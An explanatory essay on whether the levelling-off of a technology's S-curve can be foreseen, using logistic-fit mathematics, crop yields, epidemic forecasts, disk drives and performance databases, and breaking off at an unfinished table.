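# Can the Levelling-Off of a Technology Be Recognized Before It Happens?

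## What is an S-curve, and what would count as seeing its end in advance?

An S-curve is a path of growth that speeds up, then slows, then levels off. Biologists have long used such curves to describe the growth of populations and bacterial colonies. Students of technology borrowed them to describe how a new product spreads and how a machine or a crop improves. The curve appeals to forecasters because any technology that follows it will eventually stop improving quickly and reach a plateau, meaning a lasting halt or sharp slowdown. Knowing when the plateau will come is most useful to planners while progress is still fast, but at that stage the data show little or no sign of it.

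### The logistic curve

The commonest formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst introduced between 1838 and 1847 as a model of population growth. It starts from a rule about speed:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the level of whatever is growing, y′ is how fast it is growing at that moment, k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches but does not pass. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the rule reduces to y′ = ky. That is exponential growth, in which every year adds the same percentage. As y nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and takes the growth with it. Solving the equation gives the level at any time t:

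y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Three parameters determine the curve: L sets its ceiling, k sets its steepness, and m sets its midpoint, the date at which y reaches half of L. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012) point out in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* that forecasters usually estimate all three by fitting the formula to data.

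Take a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.5 per year and a midpoint in year 10.

| Year | Level | Gain over the next year | Gain as a share of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 60% |
| 8 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 40% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 12.2 | 24% |
| 12 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 12% |
| 16 | 95.3 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.3% |

At first the curve is nearly exponential. Exponential growth from the same start would reach 4.9 in year 4, slightly above the 4.7 in the table, but by year 10 it would reach 99, about twice the logistic level. Around the midpoint the curve is close to a straight line, gaining 11 or 12 a year. After that the gains shrink, and the last few points before the ceiling take longer than the whole middle stretch.

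The steepest moment is the inflection point, after which the yearly gain begins to fall. On a logistic curve it is always at half the ceiling, but other S-curves put it elsewhere. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, name the Gompertz curve as the other one technology forecasters favour. Its formula is y = L·e^(−a·e^(−bt)), where L is the ceiling and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. Its inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling. So even a forecaster who correctly spots the steepest moment, at a level of 50, would infer a ceiling of 100 from the logistic formula and about 136 from the Gompertz formula.

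### Adoption, performance and test scores

People use "S-curve" to describe the paths of at least three different quantities, which level off for different reasons.

Adoption is the share of people, firms or fields using something. The classic case is hybrid corn, which outyielded the older open-pollinated varieties by 15 to 20%. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) described its spread through each region of the United States with an origin, a slope and a ceiling. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. With a slope of 0.5, the growth rate in the table above, the share took eight years to rise from 12% to 88%. By 1959 it was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, it had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because yields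 there were so low and variable that hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Adoption follows an S-curve when it spreads by word of mouth. In the model that Vitanov and Ausloos set out, people take up a technology after meeting someone who already uses it. The number of new users per year is then proportional to the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users, which is the logistic equation again. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. Other mechanisms may not produce an S. If a broadcast reaches everyone equally from the first day, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on. The pace also varies widely, and an article in Communications of the ACM puts the time to reach 80% adoption at 60 years for the landline telephone and 12 for social media. Adoption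 does have a known upper limit, since the use of hybrid corn can't go beyond 100% of farmers, but the actual ceiling may be well below that and may move. Griliches expected better hybrids or better markets to shift the ceiling for hybrid corn.

Performance is how well a technology works, such as the speed of an aircraft, the density of a chip or the yield of a field. Any ceiling on it comes from physics, biology or cost, so it can't be found by counting the people who have yet to adopt the technology. Corn again shows that performance can keep rising long after adoption levels off. *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.* (Nielsen, 2023) reports that American yields averaged about 26 bushels per acre for seventy years, rose by 0.8 bushels a year from about 1937 to 1955, and have risen by about 1.9 a year since. The spread of hybrids was nearly over in the Corn Belt by 1959, but yields kept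 climbing for more than six decades, reaching 186.5 bushels in 2025, the third record in a row (Karlin, 2026, *Record 2025 US Corn Yield Reflects Good Conditions*).

Tsai and colleagues excluded studies of adoption from their review because they wanted forecasts of how technologies improve. Even so, several of the 25 studies that passed their screening fitted curves to counts of patents or publications, which measure how active a field is and only loosely reflect how well its products work.

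A test score in per cent cannot rise above 100, however much the technology improves. Researchers measure much of AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty. If capability rose by the same amount every year without end, the score would still trace a logistic curve, rising slowly while the test is too hard, then quickly, then flattening once the test is too easy.

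*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted growth curves to the best scores at each date between 2020 and 2025. The fitted ceilings were 94% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit had a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible to reach. None of these figures estimates where AI will stop improving. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in score no longer separate models of different capability, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that scores near the top often fail to separate models in ways that matter for practical use. Scores can therefore level off near the top of a test whether or not AI is still improving.

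### The same data on two axes

The choice of axis alone can make a slowdown appear or disappear. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so steady yearly additions make a straight line and exponential growth curves upwards. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so exponential growth makes a straight line and steady yearly additions make a curve that flattens. The logistic curve in the table accelerates for ten years on a linear axis, but it never accelerates on a logarithmic one because its percentage growth falls from the first year.

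For example, *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends* (Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman, 2013) found that rice yields in India rose by a constant 45 kilograms per hectare each year. That was a gain of 2.9% in 1970 but only 1.3% in 2010, because yields were much higher by then. Growth therefore slowed when measured in percentages but not in kilograms.

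Economists have had a version of this argument about whole economies. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) fitted an exponential and a straight line to American total factor productivity (roughly, how much output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital) for 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. Actual productivity fell well short of the exponential, which is the "productivity slowdown" that economists have puzzled over for decades. There was no slowdown relative to the straight line. Productivity, set at 1 in 1947, rose by about 0.025 every year, which was 2.5% growth at the start and about 1% sixty years later. Their longer statistical comparison strongly favours the straight line over the exponential, though they acknowledge that a gently curved path might fit as well.

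Inverting a measure can have the same effect. If a system's accuracy goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, its gains are halving and the curve looks close to its ceiling. Meanwhile, its error rate goes from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, a steady exponential fall. Both descriptions are correct, though the second may be more useful to someone who has to deal with the errors. A claim that progress "is slowing" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure and the trend they are comparing it with.

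### What a forecast has to commit to

A forecast of a plateau must therefore include the measure, the level and the date. "Corn yields cannot rise for ever" includes only the measure, so it can never be proved wrong. "The average US corn yield will stay below 200 bushels per acre until 2040" includes all three and can be tested. If yields kept rising at the long-run trend of 1.9 bushels a year, they would pass 200 in the early 2030s and the forecast would be wrong. A specific forecast can still be a bad one. Nielsen recalls seed-industry experts who promised averages approaching 300 bushels by 2030. Getting there from the 2025 record would take almost 23 more bushels every year, twelve times the long-run trend.

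The forecast must also come before the slowing shows in the data, which is a stricter condition than it sounds because data lag behind events. Jones and colleagues calculate how long it takes to tell exponential growth from a straight line with the same starting slope. With growth of 2% a year and random noise of 1%, the two paths take about ten years to differ by twice the size of the noise. Grassini and colleagues needed between 4 and 18 years of flat harvests to confirm a plateau, depending on how much a crop's yield varies from year to year. Somebody who announces a plateau during those years may be the first to notice it, which can be very useful, but detecting a plateau early is a weaker feat than foreseeing it.

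### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a plateau that someone declares or forecasts but that does not come when they said it would. A missed plateau is a real one that the leading forecasts did not predict. Grassini and colleagues give an example of a missed plateau in which a published study projected that irrigated rice yields in California would grow by 1.4% a year from 2010 to 2050, even though they had not risen since 1990. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In a 2021 comparison of cost forecasts for six energy technologies, reviewed by Tsai and colleagues, both experts and statistical models tended to predict slower falls in cost than occurred.

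Reducing the risk of missing a plateau tends to increase the risk of a false alarm, and vice versa. A rule that calls a plateau after a single bad year would never miss one, but it would have given a false alarm in 2012, when drought cut the American corn harvest to 22% below trend. Yields have since set a string of records. A rule that waits for eighteen flat years would not be triggered by bad weather, but it would recognize a plateau almost two decades late. Forecasters who work from theory face the same trade-off. One who believes every argument for a coming limit will catch the real limits along with many imaginary ones. If a trend runs for 29 years and breaks in the thirtieth, one who always extends it will be right 29 times out of 30 and wrong the only time anyone needed the warning. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but simply becoming more or less cautious trades one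 for the other. A forecaster's correct calls therefore mean little without a count of the false alarms.

The oldest argument for expecting a plateau is that every exponential ends. Derek Price, a pioneer in measuring science, held that the growth of knowledge must reach saturation "sooner or later", in Vitanov and Ausloos's summary. He was surely right, because a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty, and no supply of land, energy or money can keep up with that indefinitely.

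But the argument holds for a ceiling of any height. Raising the ceiling of the curve in the table from 100 to 100,000, while keeping the starting level the same, moves the midpoint from year 10 to about year 24 but changes the level in year 4 only from 4.7 to 4.9. Both curves eventually level off, so knowing that exponentials end doesn't help someone in year 4 tell which curve they are on.

A firm physical limit is more useful, since it gives a date by which the exponential must have stopped. Growth may still stop long before then because of cost or lack of demand. A limit on one technical approach also may not apply to its successor, so the component curve of a single approach can flatten while the overall trend, the best performance available from any approach, keeps rising. To predict the year when growth will end, and not just that it will end, a forecaster needs an independent estimate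 of L, and early data are a poor source for one.

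## Why does early data say so little about the ceiling?

Suppose a technology starts at level 1 and follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. A forecaster wants to know whether its ceiling is 100 or 1,000. The second and third columns below give its level under each ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling 100, k = 0.5 | Ceiling 1,000, k = 0.5 | Ceiling 1,000, k = 0.474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
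| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 102.8 |
| 12 | 80.3 | 287.7 | 228.2 |

In year 4 the levels are 6.9 and 7.3, a difference of about 6%. If measurements are typically off by 10%, a reading of 7 is compatible with either ceiling. By year 6 the gap has grown to 17%, and a single reading would begin to favour one curve, but only if the forecaster already knew that the growth rate was exactly 0.5.

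The forecaster usually has to estimate the growth rate from the same readings, which hides the difference between ceilings for longer. The last column keeps the ceiling at 1,000 but lowers k to 0.474. In year 6 this curve matches the one with a ceiling of 100, and it stays within 5% of it in every earlier year, so the early effect of a low ceiling looks like slightly slower growth. The two curves differ by 20% in year 8, when the technology is already more than a third of the way to the lower ceiling. Lowering k to 0.45 would close that gap but open gaps of 13% in years 4 and 6, which a careful forecaster might notice.

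The difference is so faint because the ceiling, L, affects growth only through the factor (1 − y/L) in the logistic equation, y′ = k(1 − y/L)y. When the level, y, is 7, this factor is 0.93 for a ceiling of 100 and 0.993 for a ceiling of 1,000, so a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the speed of growth by about 6%. Telling a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 10,000 at the same level would require detecting a difference of 0.6%.

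### Identifiable in principle, but not in practice

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data could determine its value. Structural identifiability assumes perfect data, while practical identifiability concerns the limited, noisy data available in practice. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) proved in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* that a generalized form of the logistic curve is structurally identifiable. A perfect record of new cases would determine its growth rate, its ceiling and the extra exponent that distinguishes it from the ordinary logistic curve.

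For the ordinary logistic curve, three exact readings are enough. On such a curve 1/y falls exponentially towards 1/L, so with three equally spaced readings, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ standing for 1 divided by each of them, the ceiling is

L = (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂) / (z₁z₃ − z₂²)

The exact levels in years 0, 2 and 4 on the lower curve are 1, 2.672 and 6.945, and from these the formula returns the correct ceiling of 100. If the last reading is 1% too low, it returns 73. If that reading is too high by 1%, it returns 156, and by 2%, 347. At 3% too high, no ceiling fits the readings, because the level would have grown by a larger factor in the second two years than in the first two, which never happens on a logistic curve. The ceiling is therefore structurally identifiable from these three readings, but practically unidentifiable once they contain realistic measurement error.

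Larger simulations give the same result. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), Karami, Smirnova and colleagues simulated epidemics whose cumulative cases followed the generalized logistic curve to a final total of 20,000. They added noise, fitted the correct model to longer and longer stretches of the data, and repeated this 500 times for each stretch. They could estimate the growth rate closely before the cumulative curve reached its inflection point, where new cases peak. But the top of the 95% confidence interval for the final total was typically more than ten times the bottom until the data came near the peak or passed it. In the noisier simulations, this uncertainty could increase as growth began to slow.

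Karami and colleagues also applied the model to the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco. They restricted the final total to between 28,310 and 30,000 from the outset. They took that range from the complete epidemic, so nobody could have supplied it while the disease was spreading.

Early data do establish a minimum for the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* examines the growth of spheroids (small balls of cells) and describes their maximum size as "one-sided identifiable" from early measurements. Five days of simulated observations could show that the maximum was larger than any size yet observed, but could not put an upper limit on it.

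### Growth and damping

These examples all assume that the curve is logistic, which is generous to the forecaster. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, drop the assumption and write the equation for S-shaped growth more generally:

y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here k is the growth rate as before, and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero as y reaches the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case in which H falls in a straight line, H = 1 − y/L. Early on, H is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, so early data contain a lot of information about k but very little about H. Estimating the ceiling requires knowing where H reaches zero, which is at the opposite end of the curve from the early data.

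On a logistic curve, damping at least begins immediately, and so leaves a faint trace of L even in the first readings. A real process need not behave that way. Sandberg and colleagues give the example

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values in the bracket. As long as y is below half the ceiling, the second value is more than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is exactly exponential. With ceilings of 100 and 1,000, two such curves with the same start and growth rate are identical up to a level of 50. At that point one begins to slow, while the other continues at the full rate until it reaches 500. Infinitely many perfect readings below 50 could not distinguish them, so the ceiling is now unidentifiable even in principle, and better instruments would not help.

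The formula is artificial, but Sandberg and colleagues regard it as a crude approximation to many real cases. They also simulated a contagion in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. Two very different combinations of immunity and incubation period produced the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverged sharply. The same problem can arise with a new product if the first buyers are enthusiasts and most other people behave differently, because sales to enthusiasts then give no information about how many others will ever buy. For a machine's performance, the equivalent would be an obstacle that has no effect until performance gets close to it.

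A forecaster can always get a ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to early data, but that ceiling comes from the forecaster's assumption that the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises. The narrower the estimated range for the ceiling, the more misleading it is.

Later data have the opposite weakness. Sandberg and colleagues describe an analysis of a similar growth model in which early readings were sensitive almost only to the growth rate, k, and readings after the inflection point almost only to the ceiling, L. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found a similar pattern for logistic growth. For a fixed number of observations, estimates of the growth rate and starting level were more precise when all the observations came from the early and middle parts of the curve than when some came from the end. But early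 and middle observations alone left an extremely wide range for the ceiling. How much a forecaster can learn therefore depends more on which part of the curve the readings come from than on how many there are.

### Is half the curve enough?

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis made the best-known attempt to work out how much of the curve a forecaster needs. They simulated data with many combinations of noise and record length, made about 35,000 logistic fits, and tabulated the errors. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis put the confidence at 95% and the number of fits at 40,000.

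Once a genuine logistic curve has reached its inflection point, an estimate of a true ceiling of 100 would usually fall between 80 and 120, which is accurate enough for many plans. But this rule depends on assumptions that are hard to check at the time.

It assumes that growth is logistic, since the simulated data were. Modis defends this assumption by treating logistic growth as a natural law wherever something that can multiply competes for a limited resource. He adds that the law holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning that the future contains the same kinds of events as the period covered by the data. If competitors have launched powerful new products throughout that period, another launch shouldn't upset the forecast, but an unprecedented event may.

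The rule also requires the forecaster to know how large the errors are. Modis concedes that outside games of chance their size is usually a rough guess. When he returned to his figures on American AIDS victims ten years later, the official numbers for the same years had changed by up to 80%.

The hardest condition to verify is that the data cover half the curve, because "half" depends on the ceiling, which the forecaster is trying to find. Modis's later wording refers to half of the *fitted* curve, which makes the problem worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level. When a fit does this, the data will appear to cover half the curve, however far away the real ceiling is.

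Even with data from more than half the curve, the estimate of the ceiling depends heavily on the noise. In December 2025 the mathematician John D. Cook published a small experiment, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. He drew 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added errors of about 0.05. When the points stopped at the inflection point or earlier, his software failed to find a best fit. When they extended to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and at 95% they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

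Cook's results are consistent with the rule of thumb. He reported the most extreme estimates from repeated trials, and his early data were much less accurate than the rule requires, because an error of 0.05 is several times larger than the lowest points on his curve. More readings from the same part of the curve would not have made the forecast reliable. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 points from the first 12% of the climb, which narrowed the estimate of the growth rate to between 0.91 and 1.01 (the true value was 1) but still left the ceiling poorly determined.

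### A close fit does not identify the curve

A forecaster who doubts that growth is logistic might try several formulas, but measures of fit alone are an inadequate guide to choosing among them. Meade and Islam (1998) tested this in *Technological Forecasting*. They collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then generated data from known models and checked whether a forecaster could identify the right one. Identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best single model, and Meade and Islam had more success averaging the forecasts of several.

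Early data provides little information about the ceiling because goodness of fit measures agreement with the part of the curve already observed, while the candidate curves differ mainly in the part still to come. For example, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches 35.5 after eight years. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of about 220,000 can match it to within 4% throughout those years. With errors of 10%, a forecaster would have little basis for preferring either curve, although by year 12 the logistic curve is at 80 and the Gompertz curve is at 141.

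More flexible formulas don't solve the problem, because the same data must then determine more parameters. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam concluded that no single model is best for every process. They also found that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. Fitting a curve may therefore be a poor way to find a ceiling and still do as well as more elaborate methods.

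### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Forecast errors are often more likely to fall on one side than the other, so averaging many forecasts does not cancel them out. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated contagion as it spread, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection point arrived. Since a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, placing that point at the forecast date means forecasting a ceiling of twice the current level. On the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a forecaster who made this error in year 6 would forecast a ceiling of about 40.

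Such a forecaster says every year that the slowdown is just beginning, and is right in only one year. Sandberg and colleagues see the same pattern in decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak.

The three-reading formula shows one way the bias can arise. Suppose the first two readings are exact and the last has random errors of 10% that follow a bell curve. The formula then gives a ceiling below the true value of 100 in half of all cases, a ceiling above it in only 11%, and no ceiling in the other 39%. If a forecaster discards the cases with no ceiling as failed fits, more than four in five of the remaining estimates are too low.

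Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, measured the bias for the Bass model. The Bass model is a standard account of how new products spread, in which some buyers act independently and others imitate earlier buyers. They had noticed that published estimates of the final market were often close to the number of people who had already bought. In data on twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by roughly 5% for each 10% increase in the observed number of adopters.

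A changing market could explain that pattern, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model. The pattern remained, at about the same size. In conditions typical of marketing, the fits could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30%. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, had fewer points, or ended further below the ceiling. They attribute it to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data vary too little to determine so many parameters separately. When they tried more flexible models on six of the innovations, the estimates drifted more.

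Modis, who estimated in 2007 that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits, also warns that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings. He corrects for this by trying several fits and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that the miss was within the error he should have expected, which is fair, but it was in the same direction as the bias he warns about.

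Early estimates of the ceiling can be too high as well as too low, depending on the shape of the data, as Bemmaor and Lee (2002) showed in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*. If adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass model allows, estimates of the ceiling fall as more data arrive, so the early ones were too high by comparison. When the Bass model was correct, estimates rose with more data, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found. Bemmaor and Lee also tried a more flexible model on real products. It forecast one period ahead more accurately than the Bass model, but its accuracy declined faster at two and three periods ahead. A forecaster therefore can't add 20% to every fitted ceiling, because the correction depends on the shape of a curve that is still incomplete.

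### COVID-19 as a test

The pandemic gave forecasters daily data, a well-understood mechanism and a strong reason to ask when growth would stop. Many fitted S-curves to cumulative cases. In hindsight, logistic curves described the early Chinese outbreaks well, but they were poor at forecasting. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual count was at least ten times as high. Part of the error came from later waves that the model did not include, and government failures may have added to it, but Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasts consistently underestimated the size and length of outbreaks.

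Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added lockdown to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March and an outcome with a 26% chance can still happen. But it does show that, less than three weeks before the peak, the data were not enough to establish whether one was coming.

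Cleaner data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from their own model, with settings under which the epidemic escapes control. Fitting the model to only the growth phase still left a wide range of possible outcomes, with a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Adding days of data did not always narrow the range.

Spain's curve was already bending by late March, but in the model a lockdown bends the curve even if it is too weak to stop the epidemic. In that case, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate. Logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent that outcome because they always have a ceiling, so anyone who fitted one to the bend would have forecast a halt even if the lockdown was too weak.

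## Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

Fitting an S-curve to a technology assumes that it will follow one. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, made the best-known argument for this assumption in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into improving it. At first, effort brings little improvement, because researchers don't yet know what matters. Once they do, each extra dollar buys a large improvement. Returns then shrink as performance nears a physical limit, and a rival technology with a higher limit takes over. In tyre cord, for example, rayon replaced cotton, nylon replaced rayon, and polyester replaced nylon. DuPont kept investing in nylon and lost much of the market to Celanese, which had backed polyester.

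The idea that technologies follow S-curves remains common. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) assumes that innovation grows exponentially until it saturates, and gives the clock frequency of computer chips as an example. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) list studies that found S-curves in many fields, including one study that covered 56 groups of technologies. But they know of no quantitative work confirming that every field eventually follows an S-curve.

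Another difficulty with Foster's version is that its horizontal axis shows effort rather than time, so predicting the year of a plateau requires a forecast of research spending as well as an estimate of the limit.

### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the S-curve account on the disk-drive industry in two 1992 papers. A drive's performance depends on its components, such as the magnetic heads that read and write data, and on its architecture, or how the components fit together. In the first paper, he found that individual components improved along S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different firms.

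Magnetic heads show how this could happen. By the late 1970s, manufacturers could either keep refining heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, or switch to thin-film heads, made by a process similar to chipmaking. IBM began selling drives with thin-film heads in 1979, while other firms went on improving ferrite heads for years. Christensen found that some firms got far more performance out of an established component than others had thought worth pursuing. He also found that firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over these firms.

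He suggested that a lack of progress may result from a forecast that a technology is maturing. If engineers believe that a component is near its limit, they move their budget to its successor, and the old component stops improving at that firm. The forecast then looks correct, although nobody has tested the limit. His evidence comes from one industry, and firms that gave up early may simply have been worse at refining the old design. Still, if a competitor could go well beyond one firm's plateau, that plateau was poor evidence of a physical limit.

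The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992), found that newcomers had an advantage over established firms in new architectures but not in new components. Foster's picture of an attacker arriving with a better technology therefore fitted only part of the industry's history.

Expectations of progress can also keep a technology improving. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore suggested that chip firms invested heavily to match the progress that Moore's law predicted, according to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012).

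### Steps and long waits

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis ran a broader test on 14 technologies from four markets. They objected that researchers often defined a radical innovation by its effects. If every jump in performance counts as the start of a new technology, nobody can observe a second burst of improvement in an old one. Sood and Tellis instead distinguished technologies by the scientific principle they use, then tracked each one on a quality that mattered to buyers, such as printer resolution.

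On the standard account, a new technology's performance should follow a single S-curve that starts below the older technology's curve, crosses it once and ends above it. Most of the histories looked more like staircases, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. In lighting, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps went years without improving and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve during that period would have mistaken a temporary pause for the technology's limit.

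Some of the steps may come from how performance is measured. The performance of products on sale changes only when a firm launches a better one, so even steady progress in the laboratory will look stepped. A technology can also improve in price or size while its resolution stays the same. But this doesn't make the single S-curve a better forecasting tool, because a forecaster would have to work with the same stepped data.

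Sood and colleagues extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 technology-years of data. Their Step And Wait model estimates the size of the next improvement (the step) and the time until it arrives (the wait). Its predictors include a technology's age, its past steps and waits, and the number of competing technologies. The model predicted performance better than the Bass and Gompertz curves. It also did better than a simple exponential, which did not hold for every technology even within a single market. Technologies with long waits between steps tended to keep improving in large steps, so a long wait was not in itself a sign that improvement had ended.

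Progress in other technologies has paused for even longer. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines 11 series, including the height of structures, the span of bridges and the fuel efficiency of tractors. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. Progress resumed after most of the plateaus. The record bridge span hardly increased for 45 years from 1937, then began to rise again. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and the record then stood for 19 years.

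AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and took many of the data series from an earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, so the proportion of time these technologies spent on plateaus may be unusual. Still, the examples show that a technology can plateau for decades before improving again.

### What the large databases show

Larger data sets show smoother progress. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses cost and production data for 62 technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It measures progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a given quantity of beer. Costs fell roughly exponentially, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. Information technologies improved faster than most, but their progress had a similar shape.

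Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas in which cost falls with time, production or some combination of the two. None was an S-curve, so the comparison could not show whether an S-curve would have done better. The paper also gives no count of technologies that levelled off. It does show that long, roughly exponential falls in cost are common. Farmer and Lafond later used the same regularity in 53 technologies to build a forecasting method in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

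In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) studied performance directly in 28 technological domains. They fitted an exponential to each domain by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of performance over time. The line accounted for more than 70% of the variation in all 28 domains (r² > 0.7). Even the best fits were imperfect, and Magee and colleagues treat the exponential as a foundation for more complicated models.

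An r² above 0.7 does not rule out levelling off. The earlier logistic curve rises from 0.7 to 99.3 over twenty years and has almost stopped rising by the end. Yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of eleven readings, taken every two years, has an r² of 0.86. Some of the 28 could therefore have reached a plateau, even though all of them "fit an exponential".

Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the underlying series, with two further domains, in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. The series range in length from 14 years for optical telecommunications to 125 for electrical telecommunications. Annual improvement ranges from about 1% for hybrid corn to a near-doubling for optical telecommunications. An exponential fits 23 of the 30 series with an r² above 0.86, so it fits most of them better than it fits the completed S-curve.

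But the fits use only record-breaking values, so a permanent plateau adds no points to them. Superconductors show how much this can matter. Triulzi and Magee fitted a rate of about 10% a year to seven observations of the critical temperature between 1970 and 1995. In AI Impacts' longer series, the record temperature plateaued in 1988 for 27 years.

The databases also bear on Foster's claim about effort. If performance grows as e^(kt) and cumulative effort as e^(gt), then eliminating time gives

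performance ∝ effort^(k/g)

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out this relationship for production. If performance doubles every six years and effort every three, k/g is one half, and each doubling of performance takes four times as much effort. Returns to effort then diminish from the start, but performance keeps growing exponentially as long as effort does. If annual spending stopped growing, progress would slow even with no physical limit nearby. Falling returns on research are therefore weak evidence that a physical limit is close.

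Magee and colleagues confirmed Sahal's relationship where all the underlying trends were close to exponential. But when they measured effort by patents, the fit was very poor in 9 of the 28 domains. In their 2014 working paper, they also report that performance improved exponentially even in domains where patenting did not grow exponentially. Either patents are a poor measure of effort, or effort explains less of the pace of improvement than Foster thought.

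### How S-curves can add up to a steady trend

Staircases, S-curves and exponentials can all describe the same history, depending on what counts as one technology. Suppose three approaches to the same task follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.5. Each approach after the first has ten times the ceiling of the one before and reaches its midpoint ten years later.

| Year | Approach A (ceiling 100) | Approach B (ceiling 1,000) | Approach C (ceiling 10,000) | Best available |
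|---|---|---|---|---|
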